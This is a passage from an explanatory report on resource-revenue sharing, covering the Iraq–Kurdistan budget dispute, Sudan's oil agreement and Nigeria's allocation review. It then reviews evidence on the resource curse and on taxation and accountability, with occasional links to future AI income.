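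In August 2026 Shehu announced that the new review was complete and the legislative proposals were ready to send on. He did not disclose the new percentages, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *RMAFC completes review of revenue allocation formula*, which dates the last full review to 1992. The president still has to present a formula to the National Assembly, with elections due in early 2027, and the old one applies until the Assembly passes a replacement. No new formula can give the producing states less than 13 percent without a constitutional amendment, though it could change how the other 87 percent is divided. The commission is also still trying to settle which oil belongs to which state. On 12 November it began another verification of oil and gas wells in Owerri, the capital of Imo, where Shehu appealed for a fair division of the 13 percent among the producing states, according to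 Obiechina's (2026) *RMAFC advocates fair share of 13% revenue derivation among oil producing states*.

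## Whether a rival is paid its promised share: Iraq and the Kurdistan Region

The Kurdistan Region of northern Iraq has its own government. Unlike Nigeria's oil-producing states, it also has an army and has sold its own oil, exporting it for nine years without Baghdad's consent. The Region can keep its oil if Baghdad underpays it, and Baghdad can stop paying if the Region keeps its oil. Both have done so repeatedly since 2014, and the Region's civil servants have gone months without salaries.

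The Region has about 6.5 million people, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Kurdistan Region of Iraq*. The Region has governed itself since the early 1990s, after Saddam Hussein's forces had killed thousands of Kurds and destroyed thousands of their villages. Many Kurds wanted independence, or at least an income that Baghdad couldn't cut off, while most Arab politicians wanted to keep the country and its oil under one government. The 2005 constitution recognised the Region but left the question of oil largely unsettled.

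### What the constitution leaves open

Article 111 of Iraq's constitution makes all Iraqis the owners of the country's oil and gas, according to the English text in Constitute Project's *Iraq 2005* (2005). Under Article 112, the federal government manages oil from "present fields" with the producing regions and governorates (provinces), provided that it distributes the revenue fairly and in proportion to population. Areas that Saddam's government had deprived would get an extra share for a limited period. Parliament was to settle the details by law.

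None of these clauses contains a percentage. The Region's share of about 17 percent of the federal budget came from a political agreement, although the Middle East Institute writes that the Region is constitutionally entitled to it. Article 121 entitles regions to an "equitable share" that takes account of their resources, needs and population, so Baghdad could argue that a region with its own oil income should get less. Article 106 provides for a commission to check that regions receive their "established percentages", but does not specify who establishes them.

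Parliament never passed the oil law, despite drafts in 2007 and 2011 (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Iraqi Supreme Court casts doubt over legitimacy of Kurdistan's oil and gas*). Both sides therefore interpret Article 112 for themselves. *The Iraqi Oil and Gas Dispute between Baghdad and Erbil* (Smeekens and Keil, 2022) argues that "present fields" means those already producing in 2005, when the Region had none. If so, the Region controls its newer fields, because Article 115 leaves unassigned powers to the regions. Baghdad claims authority over all oil development under the second half of Article 112, which says that the governments should plan it together. In 2007 the Region passed its own oil law and began signing contracts with foreign companies.

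Iraq's constitution is hard to amend. A change needs two-thirds of parliament and a national referendum, and one that reduces a region's powers also needs the consent of that region's parliament and voters. The Kurdistan Region can therefore veto a cut to its powers, but the constitution doesn't guarantee it a specific share of revenue. Nigeria's constitution does set a share for the oil states, 13 percent, though they have no such veto.

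### From 17 percent to 12.67

Iraqi and Kurdish leaders settled on a 17 percent share for the Kurdistan Region in the mid-2000s, and parliament repeated it in each year's budget law. In early 2014 Baghdad stopped paying. *Austerity and resistance* (2025), a working paper from the London School of Economics, describes the cuts as retaliation for the Region's independent oil exports, but Smeekens and Keil say the Region began exporting only after the payments stopped that February. Both accounts have some basis, because the Region had started pumping oil to the Turkish coast around the turn of the year but didn't sell its first cargo until May.

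The Kurdistan Regional Government (KRG) had counted on both incomes. It delayed salaries, then formally withheld part of them, suspended promotions and almost stopped hiring. Oil prices collapsed later in 2014, while the KRG's army was fighting Islamic State.

In September 2017 the Region voted overwhelmingly for independence in a referendum. Baghdad responded by suspending international flights to the Region and retaking the oil-rich province of Kirkuk. The 2018 budget then cut the Region's share by about a quarter, to 12.67 percent. *The Kurdistan Region's share of Iraq's 2024 budget* (Tabaqchali 2024) dates the change to the 2017 budget instead. Baghdad defended the new figure as an estimate of the Region's share of the population, which Kurdish leaders disputed. Parliament needed only an ordinary budget law to make the cut.

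### The court ruling and the closed pipeline

On 15 February 2022 the Federal Supreme Court struck down the Region's oil law. According to Vinson & Elkins' *The Iraqi Federal Supreme Court in Case 59/Federal/2012*, the judges ordered the Region to hand over all its oil and allowed the federal oil ministry to seek to cancel the Region's contracts. They also told the ministry and the federal auditors to work out the Region's budget share, but only after the KRG had carried out the rest of the ruling, so that the Region's people would receive their money without delay.

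Smeekens and Keil think the court misread the constitution and should have identified particular unlawful articles instead of annulling the whole law. They also find the timing suspicious, because one of the two cases dated from 2012 and the judges decided it while parties were negotiating a new government. The KRG refused to comply, and its judicial council declared that the oil law remained in force, according to JURIST's *Kurdistan Regional Government disregards Iraq Supreme Court oil ruling* (2022).

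Iraq's highest court had been unable to stop the Kurdistan Region from exporting oil through Turkey. In March 2023 arbitrators in Paris found that Turkey had broken its pipeline agreement with Iraq by carrying Kurdish oil without Baghdad's approval. Turkey closed the pipeline, and the Region lost its main export route.

Three months later, Iraq's parliament passed a budget for 2023 to 2025 that made the Region's funding depend on delivering 400,000 barrels a day to Iraq's state oil marketer, SOMO (S&P Global, 2023). The pipeline was still shut. The cabinet had proposed to pay about half the costs of the Region's foreign oil companies from national funds. Parliament rewrote the articles on these payments but left the matching tables unchanged, so the law's articles and tables contradicted each other.

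Parliament also gave the Region's provinces a way to bypass the KRG. The National (2023) reported that a province could ask Baghdad for a separate budget if it was denied its fair share of the money. The Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), which controls Sulaymaniyah, has long accused the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP), which controls Erbil and Duhok, of denying Sulaymaniyah its share.

### How 27 trillion dinars became 21

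The Kurdistan Region's percentage applies only to what remains after Iraq deducts "sovereign" expenses, which it counts as national costs, such as defence, debt and payments to oil companies. Tabaqchali reconstructed the calculation for 2023.

| Step in the 2023 budget | Trillion dinars |
|---|---|
| Total federal spending | 199.0 |
| Sovereign expenses | −81.9 |
| Remainder | 117.1 |
| 12.67 percent of the remainder | 14.8 |
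| Oil transport fees and other additions | +1.8 |
| The Region's share | 16.6 |

The Region's 12.67 percent was therefore 8.3 percent of the whole budget. The 2024 budget was nearly 212 trillion dinars. 12.6 percent of that, the rounded share that the Kurdish network Rudaw uses, would have been about 27 trillion, but the budget allocated the Region 20.9 trillion, or roughly $16 billion.

Some deductions are reasonable, since the national army defends Kurds too. In Shafaq News' *KRG* (2026), the KRG complains that it bears 12.67 percent of these costs, about 8.7 trillion dinars a year, without benefiting in proportion.

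Tabaqchali finds that other features of the budget favour the Region. Baghdad also spends about 4 trillion dinars on it indirectly, for instance on food rations and some soldiers' pay, which brings the 2024 total to 24.9 trillion. The formula is also circular, because the total from which Iraq calculates the Region's share already includes that share. Without this circularity, the 2023 share would have been 2.1 trillion dinars smaller.

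The Region then loses money again, because Baghdad pays according to what the federal government spends rather than what it budgets. In 2024 Iraq spent 80 percent of its operating budget and 46 percent of its investment budget, according to DG Trésor, the French treasury. At those rates, the Region's 14.8 trillion dinars for running costs would shrink to 11.9 trillion, and its 5.0 trillion for investment to 2.3 trillion. The remaining 1.1 trillion of its share was for repaying federal debt, so it went back to Baghdad. That leaves about 14.2 trillion that the KRG could have used.

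Baghdad sent 10.0 trillion dinars, which was 48 percent of the budgeted share but about 71 percent of the smaller amount. The 71 percent figure is rough because national spending rates may not fit the Region's budget items, many of which are salaries. Still, it suggests that a good part of the 2024 shortfall was lawful.

### What each side says the other kept

The KRG measures its losses against its full budgeted share. By its count, reported in Kurdistan24's *Baghdad Sent Only 41% of Kurdistan Region’s Financial Entitlements*, Baghdad sent 24.3 trillion of the 58.3 trillion dinars due over three years.

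| Year | Budgeted share (trillion dinars) | Sent (trillion dinars) | Portion sent | Months of salaries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.5 | 4.7 | 28% | 5 |
| 2024 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 48% | 10 |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 9.6 | 46% | 10 |

Most of the 2023 money came as loans. The KRG covered some of the missing months itself and left others unpaid. Baghdad sent none of the 12.5 trillion dinars the budget set aside for investment in the Region, and the KRG says this stopped or disrupted many infrastructure projects.

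Baghdad replies that the Region hasn't met its obligations either. When the federal finance ministry froze payments in May 2025, it said the KRG had exceeded its allocation for the year and had not supplied verified figures for its oil and other revenue, according to 964media's *Iraqi cabinet approves budget agreement with KRG after months of delays* (2025). Under the budget law, the Region was expected to supply oil worth about 13.3 trillion dinars a year, at $70 a barrel, but it exported none through SOMO until September 2025. The closed pipeline explains much of this. But the Region kept producing oil, and the Middle East Institute says oil went to Iran during the closure and enriched the elites of both Kurdish parties.

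Baghdad also has grounds for complaint about customs duties and other non-oil revenue, half of which the Region must hand over. Tabaqchali's estimates imply that the Region owed about 2.4 trillion dinars for 2024. In 2025 it sent 919 billion, or 39 percent of that. If the estimate is roughly right, each government has been paying about two-fifths of what the other thinks it is owed.

Iraq was also short of money. The IMF (2025) found that it needed an oil price of about $84 a barrel to balance its budget in 2024, up from $54 in 2020, and that it was having trouble financing its spending. The KRG suspects that Baghdad used the shortage as an excuse. It says that in 2024 the federal finance ministry asked for staff lists in Arabic, then with four-part names, then with mothers' names, then with biometric codes. A government paying more than a million people has good reason to check its payroll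 for fake names. But each new check also gave Baghdad a reason to delay, and the KRG says that after it had met every demand, the ministry reported a shortage of cash.

### Why neither side would go first

Tabaqchali attributes the deadlock to how the two governments wrote their agreements. Baghdad would release the Region's share if the Region handed over its oil. But the earlier agreements didn't account for the cost of producing the oil, so the KRG had to pay the foreign companies out of its share. It couldn't meet its other obligations without both the share and its own oil sales, so it kept the oil, which gave Baghdad a lawful reason to keep the money.

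If the pipeline had been open in 2023, the Region could have sold its oil itself for 13.3 trillion dinars or given it to Baghdad in return for a promised 16.6 trillion. It would have had to pay most of the companies' costs either way. Handing over the oil would therefore have made financial sense only if the Region expected Baghdad to pay at least 80 percent of what it promised, and Baghdad never came close to that in the next three years. The threshold would be lower if the Region had to sell at a discount, as it often did.

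Baghdad had little financial reason to keep the bargain, since it would have paid 16.6 trillion dinars for 13.3 trillion dinars' worth of oil. Its potential gains were political, including control over the country's exports and the support of Kurdish members of parliament. These gains may explain why it sent more money in 2024 than in 2023, although the pipeline was still closed. Under the condition that a government pays only while it would lose more by stopping, the potential loss has to include those members' votes as well as the oil.

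### Oil for salaries

In July 2025, after public employees had waited nearly 80 days for their pay, the two governments agreed to a narrower deal. Under the terms in Argus' *Baghdad, Erbil reach deal on Ceyhan oil exports* (2025), the Region would deliver at least 230,000 barrels a day to SOMO, keep 50,000 for its own use, and hand over 120 billion dinars in non-oil revenue for May. Baghdad would pay the May salaries once SOMO or the oil ministry confirmed that the oil had reached the Turkish port of Ceyhan. Baghdad would also advance $16 a barrel for production and transport, a cost that earlier agreements had ignored.

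The smaller exchange reduced how much either side could lose if the other cheated. At $70 a barrel, a month's oil was worth about $480 million, and a month's salaries cost Baghdad around $730 million. If the salaries didn't arrive, the Region could stop the oil after losing one month's worth. Each side could also tell quickly whether the other had complied, because oil deliveries and salary payments are much easier to verify than a fair share of national spending.

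The exchange still took months to begin. Drone attacks had shut down more than 200,000 barrels a day of production, and the oil companies wanted a plan for recovering the $1 billion they were owed before exporting again. Exports resumed on 27 September, after the companies joined a three-month agreement. By around the end of the year the Region had delivered 19.5 million barrels, or roughly 200,000 a day, somewhat less than it had promised. The parties renewed the agreement in late December, according to Rudaw.

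Baghdad paid the salaries for May through October. It then paid nothing for November and December, although the oil was still flowing. The Region didn't retaliate by stopping exports, perhaps because that would have cut off the companies' income as well as Baghdad's.

The narrow bargain was only a partial success. In 2025 Baghdad sent 72 percent of the 13.3 trillion dinars that officials from both sides had recorded for salaries, and none of the money for investment. The two governments also restarted exports after a halt of two and a half years, which the general promise in the budget law had not achieved. A bargain like this requires each side to have something the other wants and can measure. A country that hosts data centres might be able to bargain for AI income this way, but most countries hoping for a share have nothing comparable to withhold.

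### A year without a budget

In late February 2026, war with Iran cut off most of Iraq's oil exports, about 90 percent of which normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Rudaw reports that exports fell from more than 99 million barrels in February to 18.6 million in March, and revenue fell from $6.81 billion to $1.96 billion. By August, exports had recovered to about 2 million barrels a day.

The war gave Baghdad less money to share but more reason to keep the Region's cooperation, because the pipeline through Turkey avoids the strait. If the Region had delivered 230,000 barrels a day throughout March, this would have equalled 38 percent of Iraq's oil exports that month. The KRG tried to use this leverage in June, when its negotiators sought to reduce the 120 billion dinars of non-oil revenue it had agreed to transfer each month, according to The New Region's *KRG says Baghdad sent only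 42% of budget share in seven years* (2026).

Iraq passed no budget for 2026, so each month the government spent up to one-twelfth of the previous year's actual spending, according to The New Region's *KRG delegation holds budget talks with Iraqi government in Baghdad* (2026). Under such a rule, underpaying the Kurdistan Region one year can limit what it receives the next. Applied strictly to the 9.6 trillion dinars that Baghdad sent the Region in 2025, the rule would allow 800 billion a month, but the Region's salaries cost around 960 billion a month.

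For 2027 the KRG wants 14.1 percent, or about 25 trillion dinars, according to Mohammed's *KRG Submits 2027 Federal Budget Proposal to Baghdad*. This matches the Region's share of the population in the November 2024 census, on which the KRG bases its request: 6.5 million of about 46 million people. The New Region gives the census share as 12.67 percent, which appears to be the older estimate.

In October the media published a draft budget with 217 trillion dinars of spending and 174 trillion of revenue. It cut the Region's share to the lowest level in five years, and the KDP and PUK, usually rivals, both refused to vote for it, according to PeyamaKurd's *Fraksiyonên Kurdistanî* (2026). On 4 December Rudaw reported the government's spokesman as saying that the budget law would include the Federal Supreme Court's rulings on the Region's revenue. On 7 December the spokesman said the Region's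 12.7 percent share was the only unsettled issue (Rastinews, *Irak hükümeti*, 2026).

The Region may gain more from a smaller deduction for sovereign expenses than from a higher percentage. If Iraq deducted the same proportion as in 2023, 128 trillion of the 217 trillion dinars would be left to share, and raising the Region's portion from 12.67 to 14.1 percent would give it another 1.8 trillion. If Iraq deducted only a quarter, the Region would gain 4.4 trillion even if its portion stayed at 12.67 percent. The KRG also wants to remove the actual-spending rule. An unnamed source in its finance ministry called this rule and the oil export quota the main obstacles in the talks, according to the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria.

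### Half of southern Sudan's oil

Sudan's government made a more precise promise to its rival. In January 2004, the government and the southern rebels signed the *Agreement on Wealth Sharing During the Pre-Interim and Interim Period* (2004), which became part of the 2005 peace agreement that ended 22 years of war. The new southern government would receive half the net revenue from southern oil wells until southerners voted on independence in 2011. At least 2 percent went to the producing states first, and income above an agreed oil price went into a savings account. The agreement forbade the national government in Khartoum to withhold the money and allowed the south to sue if it did.

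Khartoum paid the south much of its promised share. By 2009 the south had received more than $6.5 billion, which made up 98 percent of its government's income, according to Global Witness' *Fuelling Mistrust* (2009). It was still owed $180 million. In 2010 it received $1.55 billion of its $1.8 billion share, or 86 percent, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Natural Resource Management*.

But the south couldn't verify the revenue that its half came from, because Khartoum sold the oil, counted the barrels and reported the prices. People in Juba, the southern capital, kept asking investigators from Global Witness, "50% of what?" The group compared Khartoum's production figures with those of the Chinese company that operated the fields. The government's figures were 9 to 26 percent lower for the fields whose revenue it had to share with the south, but roughly matched the company's for the one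 block entirely in the north, whose revenue it didn't share. Global Witness couldn't tell which set was right.

Fees reduced the amount further. Khartoum took a 3 percent management fee, and pipeline charges took another 3 to 8 percent in two months of 2008. The agreement allowed such charges but set no limit on them. If southern oil earned 1,000 units at a price too low to trigger any saving, fees of 3 and 5 percent would leave 920, and the producing states would take 18 of that. The south would receive 451, or 410 if Khartoum had also hidden 9 percent of production.

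In October 2007 the southern party temporarily walked out of the national government, and *Crude Calculations*, a follow-up by Global Witness, names mistrust over the oil money as one of the main reasons. Khartoum had strong reasons to keep paying. The south had an army near the oil fields, and Khartoum wanted southerners to choose unity in the 2011 vote, but they chose independence almost unanimously. The new country still had to export its oil through Sudan, and the two governments soon quarrelled over pipeline fees. Sudan seized some of the oil for fees it said it was owed, and in January 2012 South Sudan shut down all its oil production for more than a year, at enormous cost to both countries.

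### What became of the promises

| Promise | Still in force? | Followed? | Full amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's constitution: a fair share by population | Yes | Partly; parliament never passed the oil law | It sets no amount |
| Iraq's 2023–25 budget law: 12.67 percent after deductions | No, it has expired | By neither side in full | 41 percent of the budgeted share, by the KRG's count |
| Sudan's agreement: half of southern oil revenue | No, it ended with southern independence in 2011 | Mostly | 86 percent in 2010, on Khartoum's figures |

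Sudan's record is better even though its two sides had more recently been at war. The south's half was a fixed share of income from particular wells, so Khartoum could not reduce it by spending less or by moving more of its budget into national costs, as Baghdad can. The promise also had to last only six years, while Baghdad's has no end date and its size is disputed again with each new budget.

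## Whether income from outside taxation makes governments worse

Chad, Nigeria, Iraq and Sudan all gave people less oil money than they had promised. All four had also been through coups and civil wars, so we can't tell from their records whether the oil itself made their governments worse. Drago and Laine's argument depends on the answer, because they expect AI income to change how a government treats its citizens even in a country that starts out at peace.

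Economists and political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of non-tax income on government by comparing countries, comparing towns within one country and running experiments with citizens. Their results support a narrower claim than the term "resource curse" implies. Extra income often does harm where politicians were already hard to control. It is much less clear whether people watch oil money less closely than tax money, or whether oil has damaged strong democracies.

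### Slower growth in resource-rich countries

The modern debate began with *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner 1995), which found that countries with high exports of farm products, minerals and fuels as a share of GDP in 1971 tended to grow more slowly from then until 1989. The pattern remained after the paper adjusted for differences in starting income, trade policy, government efficiency and investment.

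Sachs and Warner estimated that a country whose resource exports were larger by 10 percent of GDP grew roughly 0.7 to 1 percentage point a year more slowly. A country that grew one point a year more slowly for 18 years would end up about 16 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been. Sachs and Warner (2001) reported that the result held when they dropped unusual countries from the data and when they included as many as nine other explanations for growth.

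Other economists doubted that the resources were to blame. Many exporters had borrowed heavily in the 1970s, when prices were high, and could not repay when prices fell. Osmel Manzano and Roberto Rigobon found in 2001 that most of the effect disappeared once they allowed for this debt. Alexander James pointed out in 2015 that some of the slow growth could be arithmetic. If oil makes up half of an economy and production stays flat while everything else grows by 4 percent, the whole economy grows by only 2 percent, even though oil has not slowed the other industries.

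### Dependence and abundance

The measure Sachs and Warner used is also a ratio, and a country can have a high ratio because it has a lot of oil or because it has little else. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil a year, but one has a $200 billion economy and the other a $20 billion economy. Their ratios are 5 percent and 50 percent. If bad government then halves the larger economy, its ratio doubles to 10 percent even though it exports no more oil than before. If the bad government continues, growth stays slow, and a comparison of countries will make oil look like the cause.

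Brunnschweiler and Bulte, in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, call this ratio resource dependence and distinguish it from abundance, the value of resources in the ground. Using World Bank estimates of that value for about 60 countries, they found that abundance was good for growth and that dependence had no effect once they accounted for its causes, including weak institutions. In a 2006 version with the same title, they called the curse a red herring, but in the published version they say only that it may be one.

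Their replacement measure has a similar flaw. *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"* (Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke, 2010) objected that the World Bank had calculated the value of underground resources from current rents, so a well-run country that explores thoroughly and extracts cheaply would appear to have more in the ground. The paper also identified an error in the data and weaknesses in the statistical method.

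When Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke corrected these problems, they found neither a direct curse nor a direct benefit. But they found that resources made volatile economies more volatile, which slowed their growth, and helped stable countries grow. Brunnschweiler and Bulte's criticism of the original evidence is therefore better supported than their claim that abundance is good for growth.

### How much institutions matter

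*Institutions and the Resource Curse*, by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, offers a theory of why resources might help some countries and harm others. In it, people with business talent can either produce something or try to grab a share of the resource rent, for instance through political connections or corruption. If the law makes grabbing easy, new rent draws talented people away from production, and the economy can lose more output than it gains in rent. Otherwise, they keep producing and the rent makes the country richer.

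They tested this on 87 of the countries in Sachs and Warner's data, for growth from 1965 to 1990. They scored each country's institutions from 0 to 1 by averaging ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. If Q is that score, and resource exports are a fraction of national income, their main estimate is

effect of resources on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × Q

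The table applies the formula to a country whose resource exports rise by 10 percent of national income.

| Quality of institutions (Q) | Change in growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.97 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 |
| 0.93 | about 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.11 |

The benefit at the top of the scale is tiny compared with the harm near the bottom. Only 15 of the 87 countries scored 0.93 or higher, so having a merely decent government was not enough to avoid the effect.

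These estimates should not be read too exactly. The ratings date from the 1980s, well into the period Mehlum and colleagues studied, and economic trouble may itself lower a country's ratings. Resources may also have weakened the institutions before anyone rated them. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) discusses this possibility and calls it a double curse, because bad institutions would turn the rent into a loss and the rent would then make the institutions worse.

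Two 2016 papers statistically compared the results of earlier studies on natural resources and growth. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) collected 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40 percent of studies in the field had found that resources harmed growth, 40 percent had found no effect and 20 percent had found a benefit. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the paper found weak overall support for the resource curse. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2016) covered 1,419 estimates from 69 studies and found a "soft curse" in developing countries.

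According to an earlier version of the paper by Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, results depended especially on whether a study allowed the effect to vary with institutions, whether it held investment constant and whether it separated one resource from another. Economists with the same data can disagree because they treat investment differently. If resources slow growth by discouraging people from building factories, an economist who compares only countries with equal investment misses part of the harm. Pooling hundreds of estimates can't settle whether to hold investment constant, and most of the estimates come from the same countries over the same decades.

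### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

A government can become less answerable to its people while the economy grows, so political scientists have studied democracy separately from growth. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* set out the theory of the rentier state and tested it on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than it otherwise would have. Ross reported in his 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, that oil states were 50 percent more likely than other countries to be autocracies and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

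Comparisons like these may blame oil for a lack of democracy that has older causes. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, and it might well still be one if nobody had. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past. If oil hinders democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises, or at least fall behind similar countries without oil. They found no sign of this, and in a 2011 article using data going back to 1800, they concluded that there was no resource curse.

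In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models on the same data but allowed oil's effect to differ before and after the 1970s. They agreed that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the earlier period, but found that from about 1980, autocracies with more oil were clearly less likely to become democracies.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil rent. Before the 1970s, a few Western companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. A ruler in 1950 could have enormous oil reserves but little oil money to spend on soldiers, subsidies or supporters. Governments then nationalised the oil fields, just as prices soared. By their account, oil had little effect on politics until the state collected the income from it.

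The timing may also have another explanation. Few dictatorships of any kind became democracies in the decades before the mid-1970s, while dozens did in the decades after, so there were fewer transitions for oil to prevent in the earlier period. Both explanations could be true, and we can't observe what would have happened if Western companies had kept control of the oil.

In a 2011 article, Kevin Tsui tried to separate cause from effect by studying oil discoveries, which depend partly on geology and luck. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. The effect was larger for high-quality oil that was cheap to extract. We would expect this if rent harms democracy, because such oil yields more rent per barrel.

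How oil protects autocrats is less certain. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in 2015 that it mainly saved them from being overthrown by other autocrats, and that dictators with more oil income spent more on their armies. Rentier theory describes a different process, in which untaxed citizens lose interest in representation. Still, the finding that autocracies with oil last longer has held up in many kinds of study. It applies to governments that could already ignore their voters, so it is little evidence of what would happen to a government that couldn't.

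### Brazilian towns with more money

Towns in the same country share a constitution, a currency and a legal system, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that confuse comparisons between countries. Ross argues in *Politics of the resource curse* that further progress will depend partly on data from inside countries.

Brazil provides an unusually good test. Its federal government gives each municipality a grant that jumps at certain population thresholds. A town with 10,189 residents, for example, gets about a third more than a town in the same state with 10,188. Economists can compare towns just above the thresholds with towns just below them, a method called regression discontinuity design. Nothing else changes at the thresholds, so if the towns just above them have more corruption, the money is probably the cause.

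*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) combined this rule with the results of federal audits of towns that the government had chosen by lottery. The sample contained 1,202 municipalities, according to *FPM Constitutional Transfers* (Alves, 2020). When grants rose by 10 percent, the share of towns where auditors found corruption rose by about 5 percentage points, and the share with severe corruption rose by about 7. The share of the mayor's opponents who had a college degree fell by about 3 points, and mayors became about 4 points more likely to win re-election.

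Their explanation is that voters can see a new clinic but not the size of the budget, so a mayor with more money can steal more and still deliver as much as voters expect. This makes office more attractive to people who want to steal, especially those who couldn't earn much elsewhere, so the mayor faces weaker opponents. Todesco emphasises in *More Transfers, More Corruption* that incumbents became safer even though they were taking more.

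The study can only show the effect of extra outside income, because the grants are not oil money and the study does not compare them with local taxes. A town with a larger budget also signs more contracts, which gives auditors more chances to find irregularities. This might explain part of the rise in corruption, but it would not explain why mayors' opponents became less educated.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil output. Much of Brazil's oil is offshore, so a town can collect royalties without gaining many jobs or much industry, which makes the effect of the money easier to see.

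*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2009), a working paper, found that oil-rich towns reported spending much more on public goods and services. However, household surveys and administrative records showed that social transfers, infrastructure and household incomes had improved less than the spending implied, and in some cases perhaps not at all. The paper also used news reports and police information and found more alleged crimes connected to mayors in places with very large oil output. These allegations were not necessarily proven, and reporters may take more interest in rich towns. Even so, the shortfall in improvements needs an explanation, and either waste or theft could account for it.

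Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that oil royalties gave mayors a large advantage in the first two elections after the boom began, but that the advantage had disappeared by 2008. The mayors had hired more public employees without improving schools or health care, and voters seem to have taken several years to notice.

### Royalties and property taxes in Colombia

Testing rentier theory requires comparing a windfall with the same amount of tax revenue. None of the Brazilian studies does this, but Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, does it for Colombian municipalities. Local governments there collect a property tax based on official valuations that the authorities update only occasionally. Tax revenue rises after an update without any change in the local economy, while oil royalties rise with the world oil price.

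Higher property tax revenue improved school enrolment, the quality of the water supply and other measures of public services. An equal rise in royalties improved these measures much less, and more local officials faced disciplinary action. Martínez thinks voters may know less about money they don't pay themselves, or care less about what happens to it.

This is the best direct evidence that the source of income matters, but accountability is not the only possible explanation. Oil prices fluctuate, so a careful mayor might hesitate to hire teachers with royalties that could halve next year. Property taxes also fall on landowners and homeowners, who tend to have more political influence than other residents. If local governments perform better because they depend on property owners, a tax on poorer residents might not have the same effect.

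Windfalls could also harm accountability indirectly, if governments stop collecting taxes. In 2012, Colombia took royalties away from producing areas and spread them more widely. According to Castaneda, municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax, so their total income did not change. Those that lost royalties collected more, but not enough to make up the loss. *Avoiding a natural resource curse*, which follows 1,078 municipalities from 2006 to 2017, also finds that producing municipalities with more efficient administrations made more effort to collect taxes.

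A windfall doesn't always weaken the link between taxpayers and their government. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts on either side of provincial borders, where a 1999 reform gave resource revenue to only one side. The districts that received the money spent more but did not lower their taxes. Whether a windfall weakens the link may depend on how easily a local government can change its taxes and how unpopular those taxes are.

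The most recent Colombian study, *The effectiveness of natural resources funds* (Ome, Giles Álvarez and colleagues, 2026), examines local budgets and recommends that governments use spending regulations as well as savings funds to limit the damage. This recommendation fits the mixed record of funds across countries.

### Whether people watch tax money more closely

Researchers can test rentier theory's claim about taxpayers by randomly choosing which people think about taxes and which think about a windfall.

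*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports an experiment with 1,863 people in 93 villages in Blora, a district in Central Java that gets most of its budget from the central government and has oil of its own. It took place in the months before a 2010 election for district head. Some participants paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of its budget came from taxes. Others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. Everyone could then send a postcard calling for better government, which took a little effort and so was more revealing than a survey answer.

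People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and less likely to support the incumbent, though Paler found little evidence that they were more willing to take part in politics. They also felt more strongly that the budget belonged to them. People in the windfall group made less effort to find out about the budget, but they were just as critical of waste as the tax group when they were told about it. Other researchers re-ran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*.

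In laboratory experiments in Uganda, Martin found that taxation made people 12 percent more willing to punish a leader who treated them badly. The increase was 30 percent among those with the most experience of paying taxes. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing money more than failing to gain the same amount.

A much larger experiment found no difference. In *On Revenues and Accountability*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) interviewed 3,653 people in Ghana and 3,186 in Uganda. Interviewers told everyone in a country that the government would soon receive the same large sum, but randomly varied whether they said it would come from oil, taxes or foreign aid. Another group heard that the aid would go to charities and other non-governmental organisations instead. Participants could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text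 their member of parliament, or donate part of their interview payment to watchdog groups.

About 60 percent of participants in each country signed the petition, and 48 percent of Ghanaians and 57.5 percent of Ugandans gave money. Ghanaians gave an average of 2.1 of the 6 cedis they had received. But people who had heard about taxes signed and gave no more than those who had heard about oil or aid, and they did not expect politicians to steal less of the tax money. About 500 current and former members of parliament also saw little difference between the three sources.

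The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect. One weakness of the experiment is that participants who had heard about taxes were more likely than the others to forget the source of the money when interviewers asked later. That could hide a difference if many of them never took in that the money was theirs. But de la Cuesta and colleagues found the same result among participants who remembered the source, who should have been the most attentive.

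The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Paler and Martin made people give up money, whereas the interviewers in Ghana and Uganda only mentioned taxes. In those countries, as in much of the world, most people pay tax mainly through the prices in shops. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that people put much less pressure on governments over these hidden taxes than over taxes they can see themselves paying. If so, *Keeping the Public Purse* and the Ghanaian and Ugandan findings would both be right, but a government could lose the benefit of taxation by collecting taxes as VAT.

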